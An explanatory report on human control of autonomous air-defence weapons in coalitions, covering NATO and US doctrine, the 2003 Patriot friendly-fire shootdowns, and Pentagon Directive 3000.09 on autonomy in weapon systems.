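# Human-supervised autonomous engagement in coalition air defence: law, rules of engagement and liability

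## How allied air defences share a picture and decide to fire

In coalition air defence, several countries protect airspace together. Their radars, fighters, missile batteries and warships work from a common picture of the sky. The best-known standing example is NATO's integrated system, which the alliance dates to 1961. The threat then was crewed Soviet aircraft coming from one direction, but the system now has to deal with anything from small drones to ballistic missiles, coming from any direction.

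Some weapons in these networks are capable of human-supervised autonomous engagement, which means they select and fire at targets by themselves while an operator monitors them and can stop them. They are built this way because a ballistic missile or a mass raid may leave a crew too little time to approve shots one by one. In a coalition, unlike a purely national force, the radar data may come from one country, an officer from a second may have decided what the object is, and the battery that fires may belong to a third, whose government accepts different rules on automated force. If the shot hits the wrong aircraft, the questions of who is responsible and who pays also involve several countries.

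Most of the public detail on how these decisions work comes from doctrine, the manuals of armed forces' standard procedures. The fullest account is in the 2017 edition of *JP 3-01*, the US joint manual on countering air and missile threats. A newer edition replaced it on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. *AJP-3.3.5*, NATO's doctrine on airspace control, covers much of the same material.

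### From radar return to interceptor

An object flying toward a defended airbase first appears as a detection, a bare radar return. Whether it appears at all depends on where the sensors are placed, which in turn depends on terrain, weather, the expected direction of attack and what the host country allows. Early-warning systems designed for aircraft and missiles have trouble detecting and tracking small drones that fly low and slowly.

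A detection becomes a track once a computer process or an operator has evaluated it. The track is the network's running record of the object's position, speed, course and identity. Units pass tracks to one another over tactical data links, the radio networks that join their computers, and NATO calls the merged result the recognized air picture. Under *JP 3-01*, however, planners have to expect that some participants will see different identity information from others, since each country's equipment implements the data-link messages in its own way and operators' displays differ. *JP 3-01* offers the modest remedy of using fewer identity labels to reduce confusion.

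Operators next identify the object, and some methods give much stronger evidence than others. A cooperative aircraft identifies itself by answering a coded radio question through its transponder (identification friend or foe, or IFF) or by reporting its identity over a secure link. If an object gives no answer, operators can try to match its image, sound or radio emissions against known signatures. They can also use procedural identification, which treats an aircraft as friendly if it keeps to the published route, height and speed. One that strays may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. All of these methods can go wrong. A missing transponder reply proves little, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, and a civilian airliner or small drone may be unable to answer the military code.

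NATO requires Mode 5, the current IFF standard, on any platform that enters a theatre of operations. Mode 5 includes a "lethal interrogation", a last query in the firing sequence meant to detect a friendly aircraft just before a unit fires on it. NATO bars the use of this query in deciding what an object is.

Patriot batteries, Aegis warships and US aircraft carriers can also identify tracks automatically, which reduces the crew's workload and speeds up the process with, in the words of *JP 3-01*, "no man in the loop". The same passage lists the drawbacks as mistaken identity, friendly fire, shots at civilians, and enemy aircraft that the system wrongly protects. This matters for any claim about human control, because an officer who personally orders a shot at a hostile track may be relying on a label that no human has checked.

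The commander decides how certain an identification must be before forces fire. Against many aircraft and cruise missiles at once, perhaps with nuclear or chemical warheads, US doctrine lets the commander accept weaker identification and a higher risk of friendly fire so that fewer attackers get through. A sample risk table in NATO's airspace doctrine allows no risk to civil aviation from any military system. That table is about keeping routine traffic clear of military activity, so it does not strictly contradict the US doctrine, but a commander facing a saturation raid with airliners still in the air would have to reconcile the two.

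There may now be several tracks and a limited number of interceptors, so the fire-control computer ranks the tracks, typically by how soon each could reach something worth defending. A missile predicted to land on empty ground may get no interceptor. Planners have done part of this ranking in advance. Under *JP 3-01*, they score bases, ports, cities and command posts by how critical, vulnerable and threatened each one is, then match that list against the batteries they have. There are usually too few batteries to cover the whole list.

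Then a headquarters or a battery assigns the track to a weapon. Commanders have several kinds to choose from. Defence Industry Europe's *How does NATO Integrated Air and Missile Defence work* gives the examples of long-range US missiles such as THAAD, the French SAMP/T system, warships and fighters. Doctrine provides two ways to assign targets. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters assigns each target directly to a firing unit. Under decentralised control, which is normal in US practice, the headquarters monitors the batteries and steps in only to spread the fire sensibly or to stop a shot at a friendly aircraft. To make this workable, the US Army puts its own air defence officer inside the air command centre, with a display of the shared picture and voice lines to the batteries. Allies that contribute missile systems should also have people at the key command posts.

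Permission comes next, and US doctrine divides it into commit authority and engagement authority. Commit authority lets a commander prepare an engagement, for example by moving a fighter into position or telling a battery to track and target the object, but ordering or permitting the firing requires engagement authority. Even when one officer holds both, committing and firing remain separate decisions.

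After launch, the interceptor flies on guidance from the battery's own radar or, when a force engages on remote, from another unit's sensor. An operator can cancel the engagement before launch, but the chance to stop it shrinks quickly afterwards. NATO and US air defenders distinguish two orders once missiles are in the air. "Cease fire" stops new launches at a track but lets missiles already in flight continue to the target. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if technically possible, keep missiles in flight from reaching the target, for instance by destroying them. This may not be possible at short range.

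### Who has to act before a weapon fires

Three modes of control describe the human part in those last steps.

In a semi-automatic engagement, the system recommends a target, but a human must order each shot. In a human-supervised autonomous engagement, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it. In a fully autonomous engagement, no human can intervene once the weapon is switched on. Writers often call these "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

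The line between supervised and fully autonomous fire is less clear than the definitions suggest. An operator who has a working stop button but only a few seconds to notice an error, understand it and press the button is still formally supervising. How effective that supervision is depends on the speed of the target, the quality of the display and the number of other tracks on the screen, none of which appears in the definition. The mode is also often a setting, so it can't be determined from the weapon's name. Patriot, for example, can require an order for each launch or fire automatically under supervision, as it did in 2003.

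Two military terms can be mistaken for descriptions of automation. In *JP 3-01*, "modes of control" means centralised or decentralised control, depending on which headquarters assigns targets. Air defenders also call a battery "autonomous" when it has lost contact with its headquarters and its commander has to decide alone, even if the battery is entirely manual.

The two scales interact. Under decentralised control, a headquarters watches the battery and can veto its engagements, just as an operator does with a weapon in supervised automatic mode. If the battery is also in that mode, both the headquarters and the operator can stop an engagement, but neither has to approve it.

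### Hold, tight and free

Commanders decide beforehand which tracks a battery may fire at and announce the decision as one of three weapons control orders (known in US doctrine as weapons control statuses).

| Order | What the battery may fire at | What this means for an unidentified track |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | No shot unless it attacks or a commander orders one |
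| Weapons tight | Only tracks identified as hostile | No shot until someone, or an automatic function, identifies it as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any track not positively identified as friendly | The battery may fire |

"Hold" here has nothing to do with the emergency order "hold fire".

Under weapons tight, crews may not fire on an aircraft they cannot identify, but under weapons free they may. This change is riskier for coalitions than for single nations, because an ally's aircraft that has older equipment, or is flying a route the battery's crew was never told about, may not be identified as friendly. *JP 3-01* warns of this "patchwork" of national identification capabilities and advises planning around it before the fighting starts.

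Weapons control orders determine which targets a battery may attack, while the mode of control determines who or what initiates firing. A battery can be on weapons tight and in supervised automatic mode at the same time, in which case the safety of other aircraft depends heavily on how the system classifies a track as hostile.

### Identity, authority, rules and self-defence

Discussions of air defence incidents regularly run together four things that doctrine keeps apart.

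Identification classifies an object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The joint commander can delegate the authority to identify objects to a tactical unit without delegating the authority to fire on them.

In US doctrine, engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defence commander. It may pass further down to regional or sector commanders. *JP 3-01* also allows a senior officer to retain the decision to fire while sector commanders prepare engagements, so that a junior officer does not escalate a crisis by accident. This takes longer, so the pressure to delegate grows with the speed of the threat.

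Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that set when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. They bind the officer who holds engagement authority as well as the crew. They may forbid firing beyond visual range or across an international border, no matter how certain the target's identification is.

Under all these arrangements, US unit commanders keep the right, and the obligation, to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, with force proportionate to the threat. It is less clear who else the right covers. Under *JP 3-01*, it extends to other US forces nearby and to anyone designated in the mission's ROE. The U.S. Air Force is more cautious. It treats self-defence as inherent in all ROE and weapons control procedures, but says it may or may not extend to the defence of others, and crews normally find the answer in the operation's special instructions.

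An invented case shows that identification, engagement authority, ROE and self-defence are separate matters. A battery guards a port. Radar and IFF data, and the track's origin, leave no doubt that an approaching aircraft is hostile, but the crew waits because the sector commander has kept engagement authority. The sector commander then gives permission, but the crew still cannot fire because the aircraft is on the far side of a border that the ROE forbid the crew to shoot across. When the aircraft launches a missile at the battery, the crew may defend itself without asking anyone. If the missile had been heading for the port instead, whether the crew could fire would have depended on whether the ROE extended the crew's defensive right to the port, or whether a commander had already authorised fire at incoming missiles.

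That last variation is the usual situation in coalition missile defence. A battery abroad mainly protects someone else's city or airbase, so self-defence alone is a poor basis for firing, and the crew usually needs engagement authority and suitable ROE before the first launch. Similarly, NATO requires a ship on a maritime mission inside an allied operations area to coordinate its longer-range missile shots with the air operations centre ashore, unless the target is an immediate threat to the ship or to units it is supporting.

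### Who sits where in NATO

The NATO Integrated Air and Missile Defence System joins national and NATO-owned sensors, command posts and weapons under the authority of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's top operational commander. *Joint ISR and Air C2*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited military think tank, explains that SACEUR has delegated peacetime air policing to the commander of Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany. That commander relies on combined air operations centres (CAOCs) to carry it out.

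According to NATO, there are now three of these centres: Torrejón in Spain for the airspace south of the Alps, Uedem in Germany for the north, and Bodø in Norway for the Nordic region and the Arctic. Their areas overlap, so one can cover for another, and together they track up to 30,000 air movements a day. The written doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, is out of date and lists only Uedem and Torrejón, plus a deployable centre in Italy.

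The control and reporting centres, which sit below the CAOCs, are ground stations with long-range radars. They identify aircraft, build up tracks and can direct both fighters and missile units. Radar aircraft do much the same from the air. The network's weapons are fighters on alert, ships and ground-based batteries. Nearly all of these belong to individual member states, which supply them singly or in multinational teams.

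When an unknown aircraft nears allied airspace, the responsible Combined Air Operations Centre (CAOC) picks the airbase from which fighters will take off. The public NATO page that describes this step does not specify who may order those fighters, or a battery, to shoot. During 2026 the alliance turned its air policing mission, which relied mainly on fighters intercepting aircraft, into a broader air defence posture with ground-based missiles and counter-drone systems. That changed the question of who may order a shot, so the omission matters more than it used to.

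The policy that allied defence ministers endorsed in February 2025 describes NATO's air and missile defence as a round-the-clock arrangement in which "national authority to defend Allies is assigned to NATO on a permanent basis" (NATO, 2025). The transfer is partial. States give NATO commanders defined operational powers over particular forces but keep full command of their troops, including discipline, administration and the power to withdraw them. The policy also provides for national command posts within the network, and calls for a balance between centralised control, which sets direction and allocates resources, and decentralised execution by tactical units.

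Other forces stay outside this arrangement and under national control. An allied joint commander has only coordinating authority over them, which NATO applies to positioning and reporting, rules of engagement and force protection. In standard military usage, this authority lets a commander require consultation but not agreement. Governments also keep their own air traffic services. If terrorists seize an airliner, national authorities respond and NATO assists. Missile warning depends on satellite data that individual members volunteer to the alliance.

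Member states can record reservations against a NATO manual when they approve it, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) opens with three. Croatia notes that its command network and ground-based air defence do not follow the NATO structure, and that it lacks air and missile defence capabilities and their coordination with airspace control. France declines to apply a provision under which SACEUR would directly task nuclear-capable aircraft, and Sweden objects to a classification of fighters by generation. Croatia's reservation is the most relevant to shared air defence because it concerns the connections that would carry an order to fire or to stop firing.

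### National caveats

A national caveat is a limit that a country places on what its own forces may do under allied command, in addition to the ROE. A government could allow its battery to fire only above the host country's territory, exclude crewed aircraft from its targets, or insist that one of its own officers approve each launch. That last condition rules out supervised automatic fire for the battery, whatever its equipment can do, and slows it even in semi-automatic mode if the approving officer sits elsewhere. Planners can work around a caveat they know about, for instance by giving the restricted battery slower targets, but one they discover during an attack leaves a gap in the defence.

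Local commanders can rarely remove caveats on the spot, because they may have no power to speak for their governments on ROE, as *JP 3-01* acknowledges, and getting agreement from national capitals takes time. US forces follow a coalition's ROE only if the US defence secretary authorises it. When those rules seem to conflict with the American right of self-defence, US forces operate under US rules until the chain of command resolves the matter. For missile defence, where engagement times are short, the manual calls for allies to have international agreements with a general set of standing ROE in place beforehand, and to train on them together.

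## Patriot in 2003: supervised automatic fire and two friendly aircraft shot down

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. The battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode and fired after an officer gave an order that he did not mean as permission to shoot. As far as the public record shows, the crew that hit the Tornado decided to launch, but the British inquiry did not specify their system's mode.

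### How Patriot classifies a track and who fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the operators sit, and several launchers. It began as an anti-aircraft weapon, and later versions can also engage ballistic and cruise missiles. According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, 18 countries operate the system.

Once the radar is tracking an object, software compares its flight profile, point of origin and IFF response with stored criteria and checks whether it is keeping to the published air routes. Operators see the resulting classification as a symbol on their screen. One possible classification is "anti-radiation missile", a weapon that homes on radar emissions and is therefore probably aimed at the battery itself.

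The people who write those criteria have to make them broad enough to catch an enemy missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from an odd angle, but if the criteria are too broad, friendly aircraft will sometimes match them. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) note that such systems work with an envelope of possible profiles rather than a fixed list.

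*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the clearest public description of Patriot's two engagement modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Semi-automatic mode requires an operator to order each launch, while automatic mode is human-supervised autonomous engagement. In either mode, the operator can try to abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that the operator can stop an engagement but has few ways to influence how the system conducts it.

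One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more cluttered and the chance of misclassifying something is higher. When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

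In the 1991 Gulf War, engagements with Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for operators to run by hand, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came home very confident in Patriot, perhaps too confident. According to Bode and Watts, official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, while a report for a congressional committee put its success against Scuds below 9%. Hawley says there were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then cut operator training and the experience level of its crews.

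### How much time a crew has

Some simple arithmetic shows why an automatic mode exists at all. Suppose the radar first detects a threat at range R, and the threat flies straight at the battery at speed v. The battery has to hit it no closer than K, the minimum intercept range, with an interceptor that flies at speed u. The threat reaches K after (R − K)/v seconds. The interceptor needs K/u seconds to get there, so it has to leave that much earlier. The time left for a decision is:

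t = (R − K)/v − K/u

The values below are round numbers for illustration, not Patriot's actual performance.

| Threat | R | K | v | u | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 60 km | 15 km | 1.2 km/s | 1.2 km/s | 37.5 − 12.5 = 25 seconds |
| Slow drone | 20 km | 5 km | 0.05 km/s | 1 km/s | 300 − 5 = 295 seconds |

In those 25 seconds the crew has to notice the symbol, doubt it, check it, call headquarters and decide, and there is time for only one attempt. If the crew wants to see whether the first interceptor has missed before sending a second, the first has to meet the incoming missile at 30 km, because the missile covers another 15 km in the 12.5 seconds the second interceptor needs to reach the 15 km line. With K at 30 km, the formula gives exactly zero. The battery would have to launch at the moment of detection, which no human approving each shot could manage.

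Each extra 12 km of detection range gives the crew another 10 seconds against this missile, which is one reason to use an ally's radar further forward.

Against a single drone, the operator has nearly five minutes, enough to check again and call someone. If thirty drones arrive together, one operator has just under 10 seconds for each, less than half the time available against the single missile. Automatic fire is therefore also tempting against slow targets when enough of them arrive at once.

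The formula assumes constant speeds, a straight path toward the battery, an interceptor that reaches full speed at once, and no delay in the computer or launcher. Any actual equipment delay would reduce the time the crew has. The thirty-drone case also assumes that all the drones appear at the same time and range, and that the operator handles them one at a time. The drone figure would be less severe if the raid were spread out or the operator could approve several shots together.

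### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 02:48 local time, Tornado ZG710 was returning as the second of a pair from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. Both crew members died instantly.

According to the Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

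That account describes a human decision. Bode and Watts likewise quote a description of "the person who made the call" as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Hawley, however, treats the Tornado shootdown as a failure of automatic operation, and US investigators described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic". The public sources don't establish which mode the battery was in, but they agree that the software supplied the identification and the crew acted on it.

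The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified much narrower ones. The Tornado's descent fit the broader criteria. The rules of engagement weren't robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

Both the Tornado and the battery had IFF problems. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Tornado's Mode 4 had passed a check before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery was sending Mode 4 queries correctly but had never loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry said only that the missing codes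 made the accident more likely. Loading them might not have saved the aircraft if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its only contact with battalion headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a returning friendly aircraft. The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, by which air defenders mean this kind of isolation, not automatic fire.

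The planning was also flawed. The Tornado followed the published speed and height for its return, but the people who wrote those procedures had not taken the Patriot positions into account. The procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF was useless to a crew who didn't know theirs had failed. The inquiry also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

The finding on training probably matters most for human control. The Army's training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and didn't focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

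*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US Defense Department news item, reports that US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's failed transponder. This is compatible with the British inquiry's account, but the inquiry also found fault with the battery's software, rules, training and equipment.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

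After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, because nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries, at a time when more than 1,000 aircraft were flying each day.

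Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, adds that when Patriot radars close to one another tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

The tactical director at the battalion's command post then told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switched on its seeker as it approached the predicted position. There was no missile there, so it homed on the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew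 knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

This was therefore a human-supervised autonomous engagement, although a human order set it off. US doctrine separates preparing an engagement from permitting it. The standby arrangement, adopted to prevent another shootdown like the Tornado's, had merged the two steps, so an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

The circumstances differed from the Tornado's in other ways. IFF could probably have done little, since the track that the battery fired on was not the aircraft. The voice link to headquarters worked, but the equipment responded to the order sent over it in a way the sender did not intend. Public accounts don't say how many seconds anyone had to notice the problem.

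The US military took more than 20 months to release its findings. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The brief published summary did not explain the misidentification. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," said White's father, a former combat pilot, in a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

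### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. The coalition had deployed up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four other countries. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success.

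The board also counted three friendly fire incidents. In the third, no Patriot fired. According to *Machine Failing*, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto his F-16, because he believed it was an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. The published failure rates differ because *Machine Failing* includes this attack, counting three incidents in twelve engagements, or 25%, while Bode and Watts count two friendly aircraft in eleven, or 18%. The lower figure better measures how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

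The 18% figure does not account for the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, compared with nine enemy missiles, a ratio the board gave as roughly 4,000 to 1. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. When real targets are this rare, a classifier can identify friendly aircraft correctly nearly every time, and false targets can still make up a large share of the few it recommends shooting. The board also pointed out that, with some 60 fire units monitoring the sky, there may have been millions of chances for a Patriot to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could happen.

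The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. The air defence systems didn't share data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone", and even its closest link, to its own battalion, was sometimes weak. Patriot's operating protocol, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than a war with a handful of missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft.

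The board wanted to fix IFF, set up safe return corridors for aircraft, and involve operators more in running the battery, with changes to software, displays and training to match. It also expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at once. Greater operator involvement is difficult in heavy attacks, when operators have the least time to use extra control, as the 25-second example shows.

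### Was anyone really supervising?

Hawley concludes that a supervisor can be present without supervising. In his experience, officials were satisfied that a human was in control if there was a "warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

Even a conscientious crew can supervise an automated system poorly. People who watch a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. They also lose track of the situation because they no longer do the work that kept them aware of it, so they are slow to step in when something looks wrong. The Army's air defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

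Vane was initially worried about the crews' vigilance and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, according to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal. After reviewing 20 years of Patriot's development, the laboratory's researchers warned against blaming operators too much.

Bode and Watts go further than Hawley, arguing that human control of such weapons has become meaningless in two senses. In the moment, the operator has only a veto and a few seconds to use it. Over decades, each upgrade has automated another task, until armed forces came to accept the reduced human role as normal without openly debating it. Bode and Watts hold that real control over a targeting decision requires an operator who understands how the system reaches its results, understands the situation outside, and can question the output. By this test, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mainly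 lacked knowledge of the situation, since it had no wider air picture. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case lacked knowledge of the system, since he did not have its current setting in mind.

The counterargument is that the failures lay outside the automation. The British inquiry's eight factors include software criteria and trust in the system, but most concern equipment, planning, rules and communications, and the inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board listed IFF and shared data ahead of Patriot's operating philosophy. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, also suggests that more human involvement can make things worse. Its example is ship self-defence weapons, which have to respond at superhuman speeds and may work less well with a human in the loop.

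This reply is weakest on training. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but insufficient. *Machine Failing*, which does not oppose automation as such, doubts that more experienced crews would have cut the risk by much, because IFF was unreliable and crews had little time or information to overrule the system. Its explanation starts with how the Army buys software. Contractors designed Patriot's upgrades to a fixed specification, and soldiers tested them when it was too late to change the basic design. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The developers did not fix this, and the Army left it out of the crews' training.

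Automatic fire seems to have been a necessary part of the F/A-18's loss. Had the batteries near Karbala been in semi-automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers would not have fired anything. Someone would still have seen a ballistic missile on the screen and might have ordered the shot, but that person would have had a chance to doubt it. It is harder to say the same of the Tornado, because a crew in semi-automatic mode, with the same symbol on the screen and the same training, would quite possibly have launched as well. The Tornado case shows automation bias, which requiring a human order for each shot does not remove. Better identification and a link to the wider air picture would have done more to prevent that loss.

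A veto is also useful only if somebody exercises it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes after learning of the engagement. In the 25-second example, an order that late would have come long after the engagement was over.

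### What has changed in Patriot practice

The first change came within days of White's death, when the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took away all their authority to engage, even in self-defence. Batteries could fire only with specific permission. This is hard to reconcile with the American doctrine that commanders always keep the right to defend their units. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, and writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No Patriot fired again in that campaign, and luckily there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot.

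The British made changes on the aircraft side. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's transponder could fail. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, addresses the IFF weakness that both inquiries found, if each aircraft and battery has working equipment and current codes.

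The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to become the Medium Extended Air Defense System by about 2015, with three radars per battery giving all-round coverage and much better data links. CSIS still describes Patriot as the US Army's primary air and missile defence system.

Public evidence on what crews do differently is limited, and much of it comes from Hawley's 2017 account. He thought perhaps the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question how the system had classified a track. However, courses had not become substantially longer, and the Army still moved people out of operator jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley also reported that mistakes like those of 2003 were still occurring in operational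 tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews met something they had not trained for. *Machine Failing*, published seven years later, credits the military with software upgrades and better interfaces but argues that it still buys such systems in much the same way.

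## What the United States and its allies let a weapon do without a human order

US policy allows an air defence weapon to choose its targets and fire without a human order for each shot, as long as an operator is supervising and can step in. None of the six allies compared below clearly forbids this, but they disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much control a human must keep. German constitutional law adds a limit that depends on who is aboard the target.

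The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense order. The latest published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. It binds only the US armed forces. An ally that buys Patriot batteries isn't bound by the directive, because exports only have to pass the usual technology security checks.

### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes systems that operators can override. Patriot in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, even with a full crew watching the screens. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as in a semi-automatic engagement.

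Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends only on who selects the target. If an operator does, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even when software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks objects and times the shot. If the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 ordered the launch, the engagement was semi-autonomous, even though the software had misidentified the aircraft.

An operator may also select a discrete group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class. The batteries near Karbala were set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles in general, so nobody had selected the false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

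The boundary of a group can be hard to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that breaks up before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. Air defenders could face a similar problem if an operator approved fire on thirty drones flying together and the raid then scattered and mixed with other traffic.

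The US military needs the same approvals for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-automatic modes as for one that is always autonomous, even if it promises that crews will normally leave the weapon in semi-automatic mode.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let those who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term". The right level can vary between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon.

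On this reading, humans have to make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to control it by hand. A commander could exercise that judgment hours before an attack by choosing the battery's location, the types of track it may engage automatically and its weapons control order.

A flexible standard has a clear advantage in air defence, because a rule that a human must approve every launch would have ruled out the second shot in the previous section's example. The drawback is that almost any arrangement can pass as "appropriate". According to Just Security, the term has no agreed definition, and the United States said in 2016 that it had left it vague on purpose.

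The directive also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intended, or break off or ask an operator for more input. Its display must show clearly which actions the system will take and which the operator must take, and give feedback on the system's status. The display requirement is directly relevant to the F/A-18 case, in which the tactical director did not have in mind that a ready launcher would fire by itself. The services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

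The directive, however, sets no minimum time for an operator to react and no limit on how many tracks one person may supervise. Under its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing.

### The senior review, and why most air defences skip it

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that realistic tests have taken place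 and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the process when the military need is urgent.

The exemption that matters for air defence covers operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A ballistic missile strike is time-critical, and a mass drone raid is a saturation attack.

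The exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon still has to meet the requirements for human judgment, testing, legal review and rules of engagement, and acquisition officials have to document why the exemption applies. Commanders need approval to use the weapon in any way the exemption doesn't cover. The exemption would cover a battery that automatically shoots down missiles heading for an airbase, but probably not the same battery if its crew set it to fire automatically at enemy aircraft flying home over enemy territory.

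The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a narrower exemption.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites | Manned installations | Installations with personnel, including defence by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | Onboard defence | Onboard defence, networked defence or both |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Covered if an operator supervises and the targets are materiel |
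| Permitted targets | Any except humans | Materiel |
| Emergency waiver | Could not remove the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

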